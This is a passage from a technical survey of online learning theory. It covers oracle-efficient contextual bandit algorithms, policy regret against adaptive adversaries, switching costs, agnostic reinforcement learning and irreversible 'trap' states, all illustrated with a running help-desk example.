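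When cases are i.i.d., a single oracle call on a number of examples proportional to ln N is enough to find a good policy. The hard example depends on later cases being unlike earlier ones. Most later work rules this out by assuming that at least the contexts are i.i.d.

### From epoch-greedy to Taming the Monster

Suppose first that contexts and losses are i.i.d., with bandit feedback. Langford and Zhang's epoch-greedy algorithm (2007) sends some requests to random teams, gives the importance-weighted losses from those requests to the oracle, and follows the resulting policy on all other requests. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) gives the algorithm's regret as order $(K\ln N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, with one oracle call per round.

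Suppose the learner explores in a fraction ε of the rounds, which adds at most εT to the regret. The estimates are then accurate to about $\sqrt{K\ln N/(\varepsilon T)}$, and an error of that size in every round adds T times as much. The two amounts are equal when $\varepsilon = (K\ln N/T)^{1/3}$, which is about 0.19 for the help desk's 1,000 routing rules and 10,000 requests. Ignoring constants, the regret is then about 1,900, compared with about 830 for Exp4's $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$. Over 100 million requests, it is more than ten times Exp4's.

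Dudik and colleagues' 2011 paper, which introduced PolicyElimination, also contains an oracle-based algorithm with regret of order √T. It makes on the order of $T^5$ oracle calls, or 10^20 for the help desk's 10,000 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the number of calls to $\sqrt{KT/\ln(N/\delta)}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly 100 calls for the help desk.

Their algorithm chooses weights Q(π) that add up to at most 1. Let μ be the smallest probability it gives to any action, and let q(a | x) be the probability of action a in context x after this smoothing. Let $b_\pi$ be the gap between π's average estimated loss and the lowest one, divided by 100μ. The weights have to satisfy two conditions:

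$$\sum_\pi Q(\pi)\,b_\pi \le 2K, \qquad \text{average over past contexts of } \frac{1}{q(\pi(x)\mid x)} \le 2K + b_\pi \ \text{ for every } \pi.$$

The first keeps most of the weight on policies that have done well. The second limits the noise in each policy's estimate, as in PolicyElimination, but allows more noise for policies that seem worse. The learner therefore does little exploration to measure bad policies accurately and never has to discard one.

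The second condition covers all N policies, but the learner can check it with one oracle call. The amount by which a policy violates the condition is a constant plus a sum over past cases, and each term of the sum depends only on the action the policy takes in that case. So the learner gives the oracle the past cases with these terms as rewards, and the oracle returns the policy with the largest violation. The learner adds weight to that policy and repeats the search until no policy violates the condition.

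To bound the number of repetitions, Agarwal and colleagues track a quantity that is never negative. After τ rounds of data, it starts at no more than $\tau\mu\ln(1/(K\mu))/(1-K\mu)$, and each repetition lowers it by at least $\tau\mu^2/(4(1-K\mu))$, so there are at most $4\ln(1/(K\mu))/\mu$ repetitions. At the help desk, with δ = 0.05 and τ = 10,000, this bound is about 390. With 250 billion routing rules it would be about 270, because a larger class requires more smoothing. The learner needs to store only the policies the oracle has returned.

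The learner recalculates the weights only after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(TN/\delta)}$ plus a smaller term. For some classes, any weights that satisfy the second condition must be nonzero for nearly as many policies as this algorithm uses, so this approach can't be made to use much less computation.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a simplified version on 781,265 news stories, revealing only whether the chosen label was right. Its error rate was 5.3%, compared with 5.1% for a learner given the correct label every time and 14.8% for one that explored at random on a fixed share of stories. The simplified version did best when it kept only one policy and explored a little at random, so the test is weak evidence for spreading weight over many policies.

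### Predicting losses instead of comparing policies

A different approach starts from a class of functions that predict the loss of every action in every context. Each function defines a policy, which takes the action with the lowest predicted loss. The oracle now solves a regression problem, often by least squares. This is usually much easier than finding the best policy, and for linear functions the least-squares solution has an explicit formula.

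The best-known example is SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020. It chooses each action other than the predicted best with probability $1/(K + \gamma g)$, where g is the predicted gap to the best action and γ sets how strongly the learner favours actions that look good. The predicted best gets the remaining probability. With ten teams and γ = 100, a team whose predicted failure rate is 0.1 higher than the best team's gets 5% of requests, and one whose rate is 0.5 higher gets under 2%.

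SquareCB allows arbitrary contexts, but it needs an online regression oracle, which must keep predicting well as cases arrive. For an arbitrary finite class of functions, the standard online oracle is exponential weights, which again requires storing one weight per function. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, point out that an offline oracle, which fits a batch of i.i.d. cases, is a weaker requirement, although its guarantees need i.i.d. contexts.

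The algorithm in *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) uses an offline oracle, and its probabilities automatically satisfy conditions like those in *Taming the Monster*, so the learner does not have to search for weights over policies. According to Qin and Zhang, the number of oracle calls the algorithm makes is proportional to ln T, or to ln ln T if the learner knows the horizon.

*Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (Levy and Mansour, 2026) combines regression with exponential weights over the K actions. When a request arrives, the learner calculates the weights it would now have if the same request had arrived in every earlier round. It uses its predictions from those rounds, lowered for actions it would rarely have taken. Round t therefore takes computation proportional to t.

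For a class of M functions, all these methods have regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln M}$, up to logarithms, but only if one of the functions is exactly right (the "realizability" of Section 6). Suppose half the requests are short and half are long. Team 2 fails on 30% of both kinds, and team 7 fails on none of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. The class has two functions, A and B, which are both right about team 2. For team 7, A predicts a 20% failure rate on every request, and B predicts 20% on short requests and 100% on long ones.

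Function A has the smaller squared error, so regression selects it. The desk then sends every request to team 7 and fails on 20% of them. B's predictions are worse, but its policy sends long requests to team 2 and fails on 15%. Over 10,000 requests, the desk leaves 500 more unresolved than it would with B's policy, and more data doesn't help. An oracle that compares policies would choose B's.

### Arbitrary losses on random contexts

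Suppose the contexts are i.i.d. but an adversary chooses the losses, so new requests resemble old ones while a team can get better or worse over time. Exp4's regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ still holds, and researchers have tried to match it with algorithms that use an oracle.

In 2016, Rakhlin and Sridharan obtained regret of order $T^{3/4}$, and Syrgkanis and colleagues reduced it to $T^{2/3}$. Banihashem and colleagues improved the dependence on the number of actions in 2023, to $T^{2/3}(K\ln N)^{1/3}$. In November 2026, Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, proved a bound of order

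$$\sqrt{KT\ln(2N)}\,\ln(2KT),$$

which is optimal up to the logarithmic factor.

Their algorithm is a form of follow the perturbed leader (Section 3). Adding separate noise to every policy's total would take N random numbers, so the learner adds invented cases to the oracle's list. Each invented case is a context drawn from the same distribution as the real ones, with a random loss for every action. A policy's noise is the sum of the random losses of the actions it would take in those cases. The learner takes each action with the probability that the leader recommends it under fresh noise, and estimates this probability from repeated draws.

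The noise has to keep these probabilities nearly unchanged when the latest loss enters the totals. The learner also adds noise at the current context, which comes from the same distribution as the invented ones, so its noise is statistically interchangeable with theirs. With N policies, the identity of the leader can reveal at most ln N units of information about all the noise. If there are about n invented cases, it therefore reveals about (ln N)/n about the noise at the current context, and the proof shows that the regret in one round is about that large. The noise itself adds about Kn to the regret over the whole game, apart from logarithms. The total, $T(\ln N)/n + Kn$, is smallest at $n = \sqrt{T\ln N/K}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$.

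With bandit feedback, importance-weighted estimates can be far above 1, and ordinary noise can't hide changes that large. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi therefore adjust the size of the noise for each context and action by minimising a convex function of the past estimates.

The number of oracle calls is polynomial in T, K and ln N, but the degree is very high. With the paper's settings, the help desk would need about 10^73 steps to adjust the noise for each request. Ignoring constants, it would also take about 40 billion requests for the new bound to fall below the 2023 one. The theorem settles a question about what is possible, but nobody could run the algorithm as written.

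It also needs the losses to be fixed before play and a supply of sample contexts. A help desk can take these contexts from an archive of old requests, even if it never recorded how they turned out, but a new help desk has no archive to use.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) removes the need for sample contexts by attaching fresh random noise to the contexts the learner has already seen. For two actions and full feedback, its algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}\,(\ln T)^2$ with only one oracle call per round, even if the adversary adapts. The algorithm could sort requests into urgent and not urgent using the 250 billion rules. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative after about a million requests.

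The proof is difficult because the adversary sees each context before choosing the losses. The past contexts therefore influence which policies are close to the lead, so they may not be a fair sample of how often those policies disagree. Buzaglo and Hazan show that the regret depends on this disagreement, and that the learner's random noise makes it possible to estimate that disagreement from some of the past contexts.

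Under bandit feedback, their learner takes random actions in some rounds, as epoch-greedy does, and its regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$. The best earlier regret bound without sample contexts was of order $T^{4/5}$. It is still not known whether an oracle-based learner can get $\sqrt T$ regret under bandit feedback without sample contexts.

### How the methods compare on data

The largest early comparison is by Bietti and colleagues, who converted 533 labelled datasets into bandit problems. The algorithm saw an example, picked a label and learned only the loss of that label. All the methods used linear predictions and approximate oracles that updated after each example. There were five main contenders:

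- **RegCB** estimates a range of plausible losses for each action and takes the action with the lowest plausible loss.
- **Greedy** takes the action with the lowest predicted loss and never explores on purpose.
- **Cover-NU**, based on Taming the Monster, trains several policies to differ from each other and explores only among the actions they recommend.
- **Bagging** trains several policies on random resamples of the data and picks among their recommendations.
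- **ε-greedy** takes a random action in a fixed share of rounds.

Each entry in the table is the number of datasets on which the row's method did significantly better than the column's, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. The table covers 330 datasets that Bietti and colleagues had not used to choose the settings.

| | RegCB | Greedy | Cover-NU | Bagging | ε-greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
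| RegCB | – | 7 | 26 | 49 | 68 |
| Greedy | −7 | – | 10 | 50 | 54 |
| Cover-NU | −26 | −10 | – | 22 | 57 |

Greedy came second although its design doesn't guarantee low regret. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the variety of contexts made it try different actions anyway. On some datasets both Greedy and RegCB explored too little, and Cover-NU did much better.

The ranking depended on the settings. When Bietti and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on each of 530 datasets, Cover-NU came first, ahead of RegCB by 37 datasets and Greedy by 93. But Cover-NU had the most settings to choose from, and a live system can't try them all on the same requests. The table scores a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as 0, instead of the usual 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every loss doesn't change the regret of a given sequence of choices, but it made Greedy significantly better on 136 datasets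 and worse on 42. Each dataset was in random order, so the comparison doesn't test how the methods cope with losses that change over time.

Newer algorithms have since overtaken RegCB on this benchmark. According to Levy and Mansour, Foster and Krishnamurthy compared methods on more than 500 datasets in 2021, and their own FastCB came first and SquareCB second, with RegCB and AdaCB (Section 6) behind. In February 2026, Levy and Mansour compared their exponential-weights method with these four on 18 small datasets and found no clear winner. They used small datasets because their computing resources were limited. The three datasets they plot have two or three actions, and most methods stopped improving on them within about 100 examples, so a test like this can't separate good methods from each other, though it can show that a new method works.

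## Environments that react to the learner

The datasets in the last section were fixed in advance, so a learner's choice on one example had no effect on the next. At a real help desk, a choice might affect later cases, for example because a team that receives every hard case burns out or improves. Ordinary regret ignores such effects because it scores every policy on the losses that occurred while the learner was playing (Section 1).

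### Tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the learner's payoff in one round.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher reward in the current round whatever the opponent does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

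A learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 104 over 100 rounds. A learner that always cooperates earns 300. Against the defector, the opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times, and always cooperating against those same moves would score only 3. The defector therefore has no ordinary regret. The cooperator has a regret of 200, because always defecting against 100 cooperations would score 500.

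An algorithm that keeps ordinary regret low therefore learns to defect. If Hedge chooses between the two constant policies, with its learning rate tuned for 100 rounds, it defects with probability at least 99% by the last round. De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, use this game to argue that minimising regret makes sense only if the environment's choices don't depend on the learner's.

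### Policy regret

To take reactions into account, we can write the loss in round t as a function $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ of all the actions the learner has taken so far. For a list of constant policies, the policy regret that Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed (Section 1) is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a,\dots,a).$$

The second sum in ordinary pseudo-regret uses $\mathbb{E} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$, the expected loss from playing $a$ in round $t$ when the adversary has reacted to the learner's real earlier actions. Policy regret and pseudo-regret agree when the adversary is oblivious. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector's policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196 points and the cooperator's is 0.

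No learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the help desk competes with the ten constant policies. On the first request, the learner's program must give some team y a probability of at least 1/10. The adversary knows the program and makes every team succeed on that request. If the learner chose y, the adversary makes every team fail on all later requests. Otherwise, every team keeps succeeding. Over 10,000 requests, the learner's expected loss is at least 9,999/10, or about 1,000. Always choosing any one team other than y would have given zero loss, so the policy regret equals the learner's expected loss and grows in proportion to T. The ordinary regret is 0, because all ten teams have the same loss in every round.

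De Farias and Megiddo give an example in which the learner can do much worse. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner loses the round if they match. The opponent has a secret sequence of ten choices and flips coins for the first ten rounds. If the learner's first ten choices equal the secret sequence, the opponent shows tails for ever after, so a learner that shows heads never loses again. Otherwise the opponent keeps flipping coins. Suppose the list contains 1,024 policies, each of which starts with a different sequence of ten choices and then always shows heads. One of them loses about 5 of 10,000 rounds. But for any learner there is a secret sequence that it plays with probability at most 1/1,024, and against that sequence it loses about 4,995 rounds. Nothing it learns afterwards helps, because the opponent never offers a second chance. (The next section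 deals with such traps.)

Even an adversary that doesn't punish a single mistake can defeat a particular algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider one that copies Exp3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability Exp3 gives it. Exp3's probabilities and its loss per round then all settle near 1/10. If the learner always used team 7 instead, that team's probability in the copied calculation would fall after each loss, and so would the team's loss.

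### Following one policy for longer

Learning is possible if the opponent eventually forgets. De Farias and Megiddo define an opponent as "flexible" if following a given policy for long enough leads to the same average payoff, whatever happened before. Tit-for-tat is flexible, since an earlier defection lowers a cooperator's payoff in only one round.

In its ith phase, De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm picks a policy at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff. The nth time it picks a policy, it follows that policy for n rounds, and it scores each policy only on the payoffs earned while following it. Short phases can make the worse policy look better. If phases of cooperating and defecting alternate against tit-for-tat, defecting earns 7 points in three rounds and cooperating earns 6, because the opponent is still reacting to the previous phase.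 With phases of four rounds, cooperating earns 9 and defecting earns 8. They prove that against a flexible opponent, the algorithm's average payoff is eventually at least as high as the best policy's, but they don't say how long this takes.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain a rate by assuming that the adversary has a bounded memory, which means that each loss depends only on the current action and the m before it. Their method works with any bandit algorithm that has low ordinary regret, such as Exp3:

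1. The learner divides the rounds into batches of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, Exp3 picks an action, and the learner repeats it until the batch ends.
3. The learner then gives Exp3 the batch's average loss, as if the whole batch had been a single round.

Let R(J) be Exp3's regret bound for J rounds. Exp3 plays T/τ rounds, each of which stands for τ real ones, so its regret contributes at most $\tau R(T/\tau)$. This regret compares the learner with an action that starts afresh in each batch, while the adversary still remembers the previous batch. After m rounds of the batch the adversary has forgotten it, and the losses are the same as if the learner had played that action from the beginning. The comparison can therefore be wrong by at most m per batch. The last, incomplete batch adds at most τ, so

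$$\text{policy regret} \le \tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

If $R(J) = C\sqrt J$, the first term is $C\sqrt{T\tau}$, which grows with the batch length $\tau$, while the second term shrinks. The two terms balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $T^{1/3}$, and the policy regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$. The table uses Exp3's bound from Section 4 for the ten constant policies.

| Adversary's memory m | Batch length | Policy regret bound for 10,000 requests |
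| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 679 |
| 1 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 10 | 40 | 6,790 |

Tit-for-tat has a memory of 1 because it copies the learner's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds against it, Exp3 with batches of 25 rounds earns an expected total of at least about 23,800 points, compared with 10,004 for always defecting and 30,000 for always cooperating.

Under full feedback, the $T^{2/3}$ rate is older. Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002), in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, proved that exponential weighting can compete with any finite list of policies, with excess loss of order $T^{-1/3}$ per round. They wanted to model actions with long-term effects and costs for switching actions.

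### The cost of switching

Suppose the help desk uses one outside contractor at a time, and each change of contractor adds a loss equal to that of an unresolved request. Even if an oblivious adversary sets the other losses, the total loss in a round depends on the previous action, so the desk faces an adversary with a memory of 1. Batching limits the number of changes to T/τ, which gives a regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no algorithm can do better under bandit feedback, again up to logarithmic factors. Under full feedback, algorithms that rarely switch actions have regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ even with switching costs. This problem was the first known case in which regret grows faster with T under bandit feedback than under full feedback.

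*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) provides the idea behind the lower bound. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk, and the loss of action 2 follows the same walk shifted up or down by $T^{-1/3}$, which is about 0.046 for T = 10,000. A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, so it learns about the shift only when it switches. It needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches to distinguish the shift from the walk's random steps, and that many switches add about $T^{2/3}$ to its regret. If it makes far fewer, it can't tell which action is better and loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, which also adds up to about $T^{2/3}$.

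An ordinary random walk drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1. Independent noise would stay in range, but the learner could then estimate each action's average by staying with it for a long time, and would need only one switch. Dekel and colleagues therefore build a walk whose steps reach back different numbers of rounds. The adversary writes the round number t in binary and changes its last 1 to a 0, which gives the number of an earlier round. The value for round t is that earlier round's value plus a small random number. For example, the value for round 180 is the value for round 176 plus a small random number. Over 10,000 rounds, each value is a sum of at most 14 random numbers, so the walk stays in range. A switch also gives the learner at most 14 useful comparisons between earlier and later rounds, however long it then stays with the new action.

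They also show that an algorithm with regret of order √T without switching costs can be forced to switch on the order of T times, up to logarithmic factors. Exp3 run unchanged therefore isn't guaranteed to switch rarely.

The table shows how regret grows with T for a fixed number of actions, apart from logarithms.

| Adversary | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
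| Oblivious, with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory of 2 or more, but bounded | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

The $T^{2/3}$ under full feedback is surprising, since the learner sees the loss of every action. But it sees these losses only for the past it actually had. To find out how the adversary would treat a learner with a different past, it has to create that past. (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir prove this lower bound for losses that may drift slowly outside any fixed range.)

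With i.i.d. losses, switching costs barely increase regret. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir give an algorithm for bandit feedback that switches only about ln ln T times and has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln\ln\ln T}$. The adversary can force $T^{2/3}$ regret only by making the losses in different rounds depend on each other.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) state in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some adversaries with short memories, any sequence of actions that keeps either policy regret or ordinary regret low makes the other grow in proportion to T.

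Tit-for-tat is such an adversary. Each time the learner cooperates, its ordinary regret against always defecting rises by 2 if the opponent cooperates and by 1 if the opponent defects. Defecting leaves this regret unchanged. A learner with low ordinary regret therefore rarely cooperates, and it earns about 1 point per round instead of 3. A learner with low policy regret must earn about 3 points per round, so it must cooperate almost all the time (alternating between the two moves earns 2.5). Its ordinary regret is then about 2 points per round.

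Arora, Dinitz and colleagues sketch a different example, which doesn't quite work. After taking the same action twice in a row, the learner earns 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. It earns 0 whenever its last two actions differed. A learner that plays A, A, B, B, A, A and so on earns 1 in every other round, as much as it would earn by never switching. It also has no ordinary regret.

They also prove that the conflict disappears if both players use "stable" algorithms, such as Hedge or Exp3, whose probabilities respond only slowly to the last few rounds. The learner's policy regret then exceeds its ordinary regret by at most the order of $m\sqrt T$. This guarantee is limited because their version of policy regret measures only the effect of changing the learner's last m actions. For example, two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting and earn 1 point each per round,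 even though both kinds of regret are low.

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) define "repeated policy regret", which compares the learner with strategies that may respond to the history of play and change over time, against opponents who respond too. If both players use tit-for-tat, each has low repeated policy regret, although each player's ordinary regret grows in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues show that repeated policy regret must also grow in proportion to T in the worst case unless there are limits on how much the comparison strategy changes and on how much both sides remember. Even with these limits, minimising it is a non-convex problem, so their algorithms rely on an optimisation oracle for such problems, replace the regret with a simpler linear version, or assume that the opponents change their strategies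 slowly.

Another possible assumption limits how much the adversary reacts instead of how much it remembers. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything, as long as the learner's past changes the losses by at most order √T in total. Ordinary regret and policy regret then differ by at most order √T, so a bound of that order on one carries over to the other. But many ordinary reactions exceed this limit. For example, an adversary that adds a loss for every switch can exceed it with a memory of only 1.

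### Policies that act over many steps

The environment can also react within a single case. Suppose the help desk handles each case in H = 20 exchanges with the customer, and in each exchange it can ask a question or suggest a fix. The customer's next message depends on what the desk did before. In reinforcement learning, the field that studies such problems, a case is an "episode" and the situation at each step is a "state". A policy chooses an action in every state, and its value is the average total reward it earns in an episode. The manager has 1,000 scripts and wants the one with the highest value.

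With one step per case, a single observed loss gives information about every script that recommended the chosen action, which is why Exp4's regret grows with the logarithm of N. With 20 steps, an episode shows what a script would have achieved only if the script would have made the same 20 choices. If the desk chooses at random among K = 2 actions, it matches a given script for a whole episode with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

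The importance-weighted estimate is still right on average. It gives a script a score of $K^H$ times the total reward for each episode that agrees with it and 0 for every other episode, so its variance can be as large as $K^H$. The learner needs about $K^H\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to estimate the values of all N scripts to within ε. It could instead follow each script for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which takes about $N/\varepsilon^2$ in total.

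| Plan | Factor that multiplies 1/ε² | Episodes for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at random and score all scripts at once | 1,048,576 × ln 1,000 | 720 million |
| Try each script separately | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Choosing actions at random works better when episodes are short or the list of policies is long. With five steps, the first factor is 32 × 6.9, or about 220.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, restate an earlier theorem that for some policy classes every learner needs at least the order of $\min\{K^H, N, SK\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where S is the number of states. When episodes are long and there are many states, the number of episodes needed can therefore grow in proportion to N, rather than to its logarithm as in earlier sections.

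The difficulty comes from not knowing how the environment responds. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2018), in *Relax but stay in control*, study a learner that knows the probability of each next state and, after each step, sees the cost of every action in every state, so it can calculate how other policies would have done. If an oblivious adversary sets the costs, the learner's regret against the best fixed policy can be of order √T.

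### Spanning capacity

Some policy classes are much easier than the worst case. Suppose each script suggests a fix in exactly one state, different for each script, and asks a question in all others. There may be millions of scripts, but each suggests a fix at most once per episode. The learner can suggest a fix at one of the 20 steps, chosen at random, and ask questions at the rest. It then agrees with any given script far more often than if it chose every action at random.

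Jia and colleagues measure this with the "spanning capacity" of a policy class. They consider environments in which the current state and action determine the next state, and count the state-action pairs that at least one policy in the class reaches at a given step. The spanning capacity is the largest count over all steps and all such environments. It depends only on the policy class and is at most the smallest of $K^H$, N and SK. The table gives its value for two actions and 20 steps, with many states.

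| Policy class | Spanning capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Ask a question except in one state | 21 |
| Ask a question except in at most two states | 211 |
| All policies | 1,048,576 |

In the first row, every policy asks questions until it reaches one of its exceptions. It can leave the path of a policy that always asks questions at any of 20 steps or not at all, which gives 21 possibilities.

The spanning capacity $\mathfrak C$ determines how much data the learner needs when it has a simulator that it can restart from any state. Jia and colleagues prove that on the order of $H\,\mathfrak C\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ. The learner uses the simulator to build random trees of possible episodes, exploring only the branches that some policy would take, and then scores every policy on every tree. With a million scripts of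 the first kind and ε = 0.1, this takes about 580,000 samples, ignoring constants and δ, compared with 100 million episodes for trying each script.

In the worst case, any learner needs at least on the order of $\mathfrak C\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. An adversary can choose the environment in which the class reaches the most pairs at a single step, and make one of those pairs slightly better than the rest. Each episode visits only one pair at that step, so the learner has to test them all.

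However, a low spanning capacity doesn't guarantee fast learning when the learner works with real customers, whom it can't send back to an earlier state. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with $2^{2H}$ versions of a puzzle, about a trillion for H = 20, and each episode starts in a random one. In a small share of the versions, the right sequence of H actions raises the probability of a reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The learner will almost certainly never see the same version twice, and nothing during an episode shows whether it has made a mistake. A simulator would let it return to one version and try different actions. Without one, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H, although the spanning capacity grows much more slowly.

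Jia and colleagues solve this problem by requiring a small core of policies such that every policy in the class either behaves like a core policy or passes through one of a few special states. Their algorithm identifies which special states are common and treats those separately. The class of scripts with one exception has this structure. Neither the core nor a low spanning capacity is enough alone. Li (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, lists the exact amount of data needed without a simulator as an open problem. Li also shows that a learner can't always benefit from an easy environment. Even with a simulator, and even if one fixed set of data could cover everything the policies reach, the learner may need as many samples as the spanning capacity requires in the worst case.

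### Opponents that change between episodes

So far each episode has started afresh, but customers may also remember how the desk treated them in earlier cases. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an opponent that chooses its behaviour for each episode after seeing the learner's policies so far. They mention a government that sets tax rates and citizens who move to places with lower taxes.

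If the opponent has unbounded memory, policy regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes T, as it does without states. Bounded memory isn't enough for efficient learning, because even an opponent that ignores the learner's past policies can force the learner to use a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H if it may behave differently in every episode.

Suppose the opponent also follows one fixed rule for responding to the learner's recent policies. The learner can treat each policy as a separate slot machine, which gives regret of order $H\sqrt{TN}$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the learner can't avoid regret that grows as a power of $N$, because the opponent's response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to another. With two actions, ten states and 20 steps there are $2^{200}$ policies, so competing with the best policy in the full class is hopeless.

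They therefore assume that the opponent is "consistent", meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret is then of order √T. In the example with ten states, if the opponent also has two actions and remembers only the current policy, the bound falls below the largest possible regret after roughly a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends this to games in which neither player sees the state directly, as when a help desk has to guess a customer's real problem from a few messages. The policy regret is of order

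$$H\sqrt{H\,\beta\, d\, T} + mH\ln T,$$

apart from logarithms, where m is the opponent's memory, d measures how many different policies the learner may have to try before it can predict the rest, and β reflects the uncertainty in its estimates. A lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$ shows that the growth with T is the best possible.

The algorithm keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and follows that model's best policy for a whole block of episodes. The blocks may double in length each time, but the learner ends a block early if the data contradict the model, so that it doesn't keep following a policy it already has reason to reject. Because the learner seldom changes policy, the time the opponent takes to adjust adds only the term $mH\ln T$.

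This doesn't contradict the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for switching costs. There, the adversary could change the losses in every round, so the learner had to keep switching to compare its actions. In Arora's games, the rules and the opponent's way of responding never change, so information from one block remains valid in the next, much as with i.i.d. losses.

The result requires the opponent's behaviour to change gradually when the learner's policy changes, and its memory to be bounded or fade at a steady rate. The learner's observations over a few steps must also be enough to distinguish different models of the world, and one of the models it starts with must be right. At the help desk, a customer who stays loyal through two bad answers and leaves for good after the third breaks the premises about the opponent, because the reaction is sudden and permanent.

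## Mistakes that cannot be undone

If a customer leaves for good after a third bad answer, no later decision at the help desk can repair the loss. Hedge and Exp4 start by giving every policy equal probability, then shift probability away from bad policies as losses arrive. This works only if the loss from a single mistake is bounded and the learner can choose freely again in the next round. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory relies on this assumption, often without stating it. In reinforcement learning, the assumption is usually that no action has irreversible effects or that the environment resets after each episode.

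Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to the horizon.

### One move that decides everything

Suppose the help desk has to move its customer records into one of two new systems, A or B, before the first request arrives. One system works, and the desk then resolves every request. The other destroys the records, and every request fails whatever the desk does. A is the system that works in environment 1, and B is the one that works in environment 2.

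Let p be the probability that the learner picks A. The learner has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both environments. Its expected loss over T requests is (1 − p)T in environment 1 and pT in environment 2. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. In each environment some policy picks the right system and loses nothing, so the learner's expected regret is at least T/2 in one environment. Over 10,000 requests that is 5,000, and a longer game doesn't reduce the regret per request.

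If the learner could change systems after every request, it would know which one to use after a single failure, and its regret would be at most 1. With a trap, it learns this too late to use it.

Ordinary regret doesn't reflect the disaster, but policy regret does (Section 8). Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the example the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They note that under some definitions of regret in reinforcement learning, a learner in Hell counts as successful because every policy does equally badly there.

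Learners that explore at random do badly even when traps are rare. If a learner picks one of ten actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the ten is a trap, it has a more than 99.99% chance of falling into the trap within 10,000 rounds.

Most theorems avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps. In a few papers, the learner knows in advance which actions are dangerous, or is given a policy known to be safe. The remaining option is to let the learner ask someone who knows more.

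### An advisor who stays out of traps

In Kosoy's setting, the learner can either act or delegate the decision to an advisor in each round. If it delegates, it sees which action the advisor took and what happened next. The learner starts with a list of N candidates, one of which is true. Each candidate describes both how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. The advisor has to be "sane", which means two things in every state:

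- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run.
- The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

In the example with two record systems, the sane advisor picks A in environment 1 and B in environment 2. A learner that delegates the first decision therefore avoids the trap and learns which environment it is in.

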